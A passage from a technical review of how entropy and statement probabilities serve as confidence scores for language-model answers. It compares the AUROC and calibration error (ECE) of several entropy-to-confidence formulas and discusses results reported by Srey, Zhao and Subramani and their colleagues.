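The AUROCs are weak partly because the models read statements that the researchers supplied, and the entropy at each position doesn't depend on which token comes next. In "Paris is the capital of Italy", the entropy just before "Italy" is the same as it would be before "France". Only the entropy at later positions can reflect the error. The negative log probability of the statement does depend on the word "Italy", and it reached an AUROC of 0.73 in English, though only 0.55 in Hindi. The same problem may have weakened the entropy baseline in the TriLens tests, at least on HaluEval, which supplies its own wrong answers. Entropy could do better on answers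 that a model generates itself.

Srey and colleagues propose comparing how probable a statement is after a phrase that introduces it as true and after one that introduces it as false. The method raised the average AUROC to 0.69 and lowered the ECE to 0.12. Its lowest calibration errors, about 0.06, were in Hindi and Thai, where its AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.60. The researchers attribute these low errors partly to confidence values that stayed close together, not to better recognition of true statements.

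### Turning entropy into a confidence score

Computing ECE requires a confidence between 0 and 1, but entropy can exceed 1. Researchers must therefore choose a formula to convert entropy into a confidence, and the choice affects the ECE.

Srey and colleagues rescaled entropy with min-max scaling, which puts the lowest and highest values in the dataset at the ends of a scale from 0 to 1. If low entropy counts as high confidence and the entropies in a dataset range from 0.2 to 1.2 nats, an entropy of 0.5 becomes a confidence of 0.7. Adding one statement with an entropy of 3.2 raises that confidence to 0.9, even though the original statement hasn't changed. When the researchers took the minimum and maximum from a separate fifth of the English data, the ECE of unadjusted entropy fell from 0.31 to 0.28.

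Two other simple formulas are 1/(1 + H) and e^(−H). The table compares them with the top probability of a distribution over two tokens.

| Entropy (nats) | 1/(1 + H) | e^(−H) | Top probability, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | Not possible |

The top probability, 1/(1 + H) and e^(−H) all fall as the entropy H rises, so they rank answers identically and have the same AUROC, but their calibration differs. If 80% of the answers with an entropy of 0.5 nats are right, the top probability matches the accuracy, while 1/(1 + H) is too low by 0.13 and e^(−H) by 0.19.

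The formula e^(−H) has a clearer meaning than 1/(1 + H) because it never exceeds the top probability. 1/(1 + H) can be far above it. If the probability is split evenly among 1,000 tokens, each has a probability of 0.001, but 1/(1 + H) gives 0.13. The result of 1/(1 + H) also depends on whether entropy is measured in nats or bits. An entropy of 0.5 nats gives a confidence of 0.67, but the same entropy expressed as 0.72 bits gives 0.58.

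Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, use 1/(1 + H) as a confidence score, where H is the entropy averaged over all the tokens a model writes for a problem. They mainly study systems in which several copies of a model work together, but they also measure the calibration of five single models on six datasets. They note that the score isn't a true probability of being right and can't be compared between models with different tokenizers.

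ECE averaged 0.39 overall, 0.28 for the three Qwen3 models and 0.57 for the two Llama models. It also rose with difficulty, from 0.11 on school mathematics (GSM8K) to 0.63 on competition problems (AIME 2025). The lowest value was 0.018, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, and the highest was 0.899, for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2025.

Such a high ECE on problems the model almost always gets wrong means that its average confidence was about 0.9 or more, which corresponds to an entropy of around 0.1. The many easy tokens in a written solution can keep its average entropy low even when the answer is wrong, just as they can keep its average token probability high. The rise in ECE with difficulty may therefore reflect the formula and the averaging as much as the model's own probabilities.

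Zhao and colleagues also counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with below-median entropy. These made up 15% of all answers on the six datasets and 41% on GAIA, a test in which models use tools. Only half of all answers fall below the median, so about 30% of the low-entropy answers on the six datasets were wrong, and about 82% on GAIA. Zhao and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the low-entropy answers on GAIA were wrong, which must be an underestimate.

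With enough labelled answers, measured accuracy can replace these formulas. Subramani and colleagues did this for token probabilities. They sorted the training examples into 25 bins and used the share of correct commands in each bin as the new confidence. The same procedure works for entropy. It can correct calibration on similar questions, but answers with the same entropy still get the same confidence, so it can't separate a confident wrong answer from an equally confident right one.
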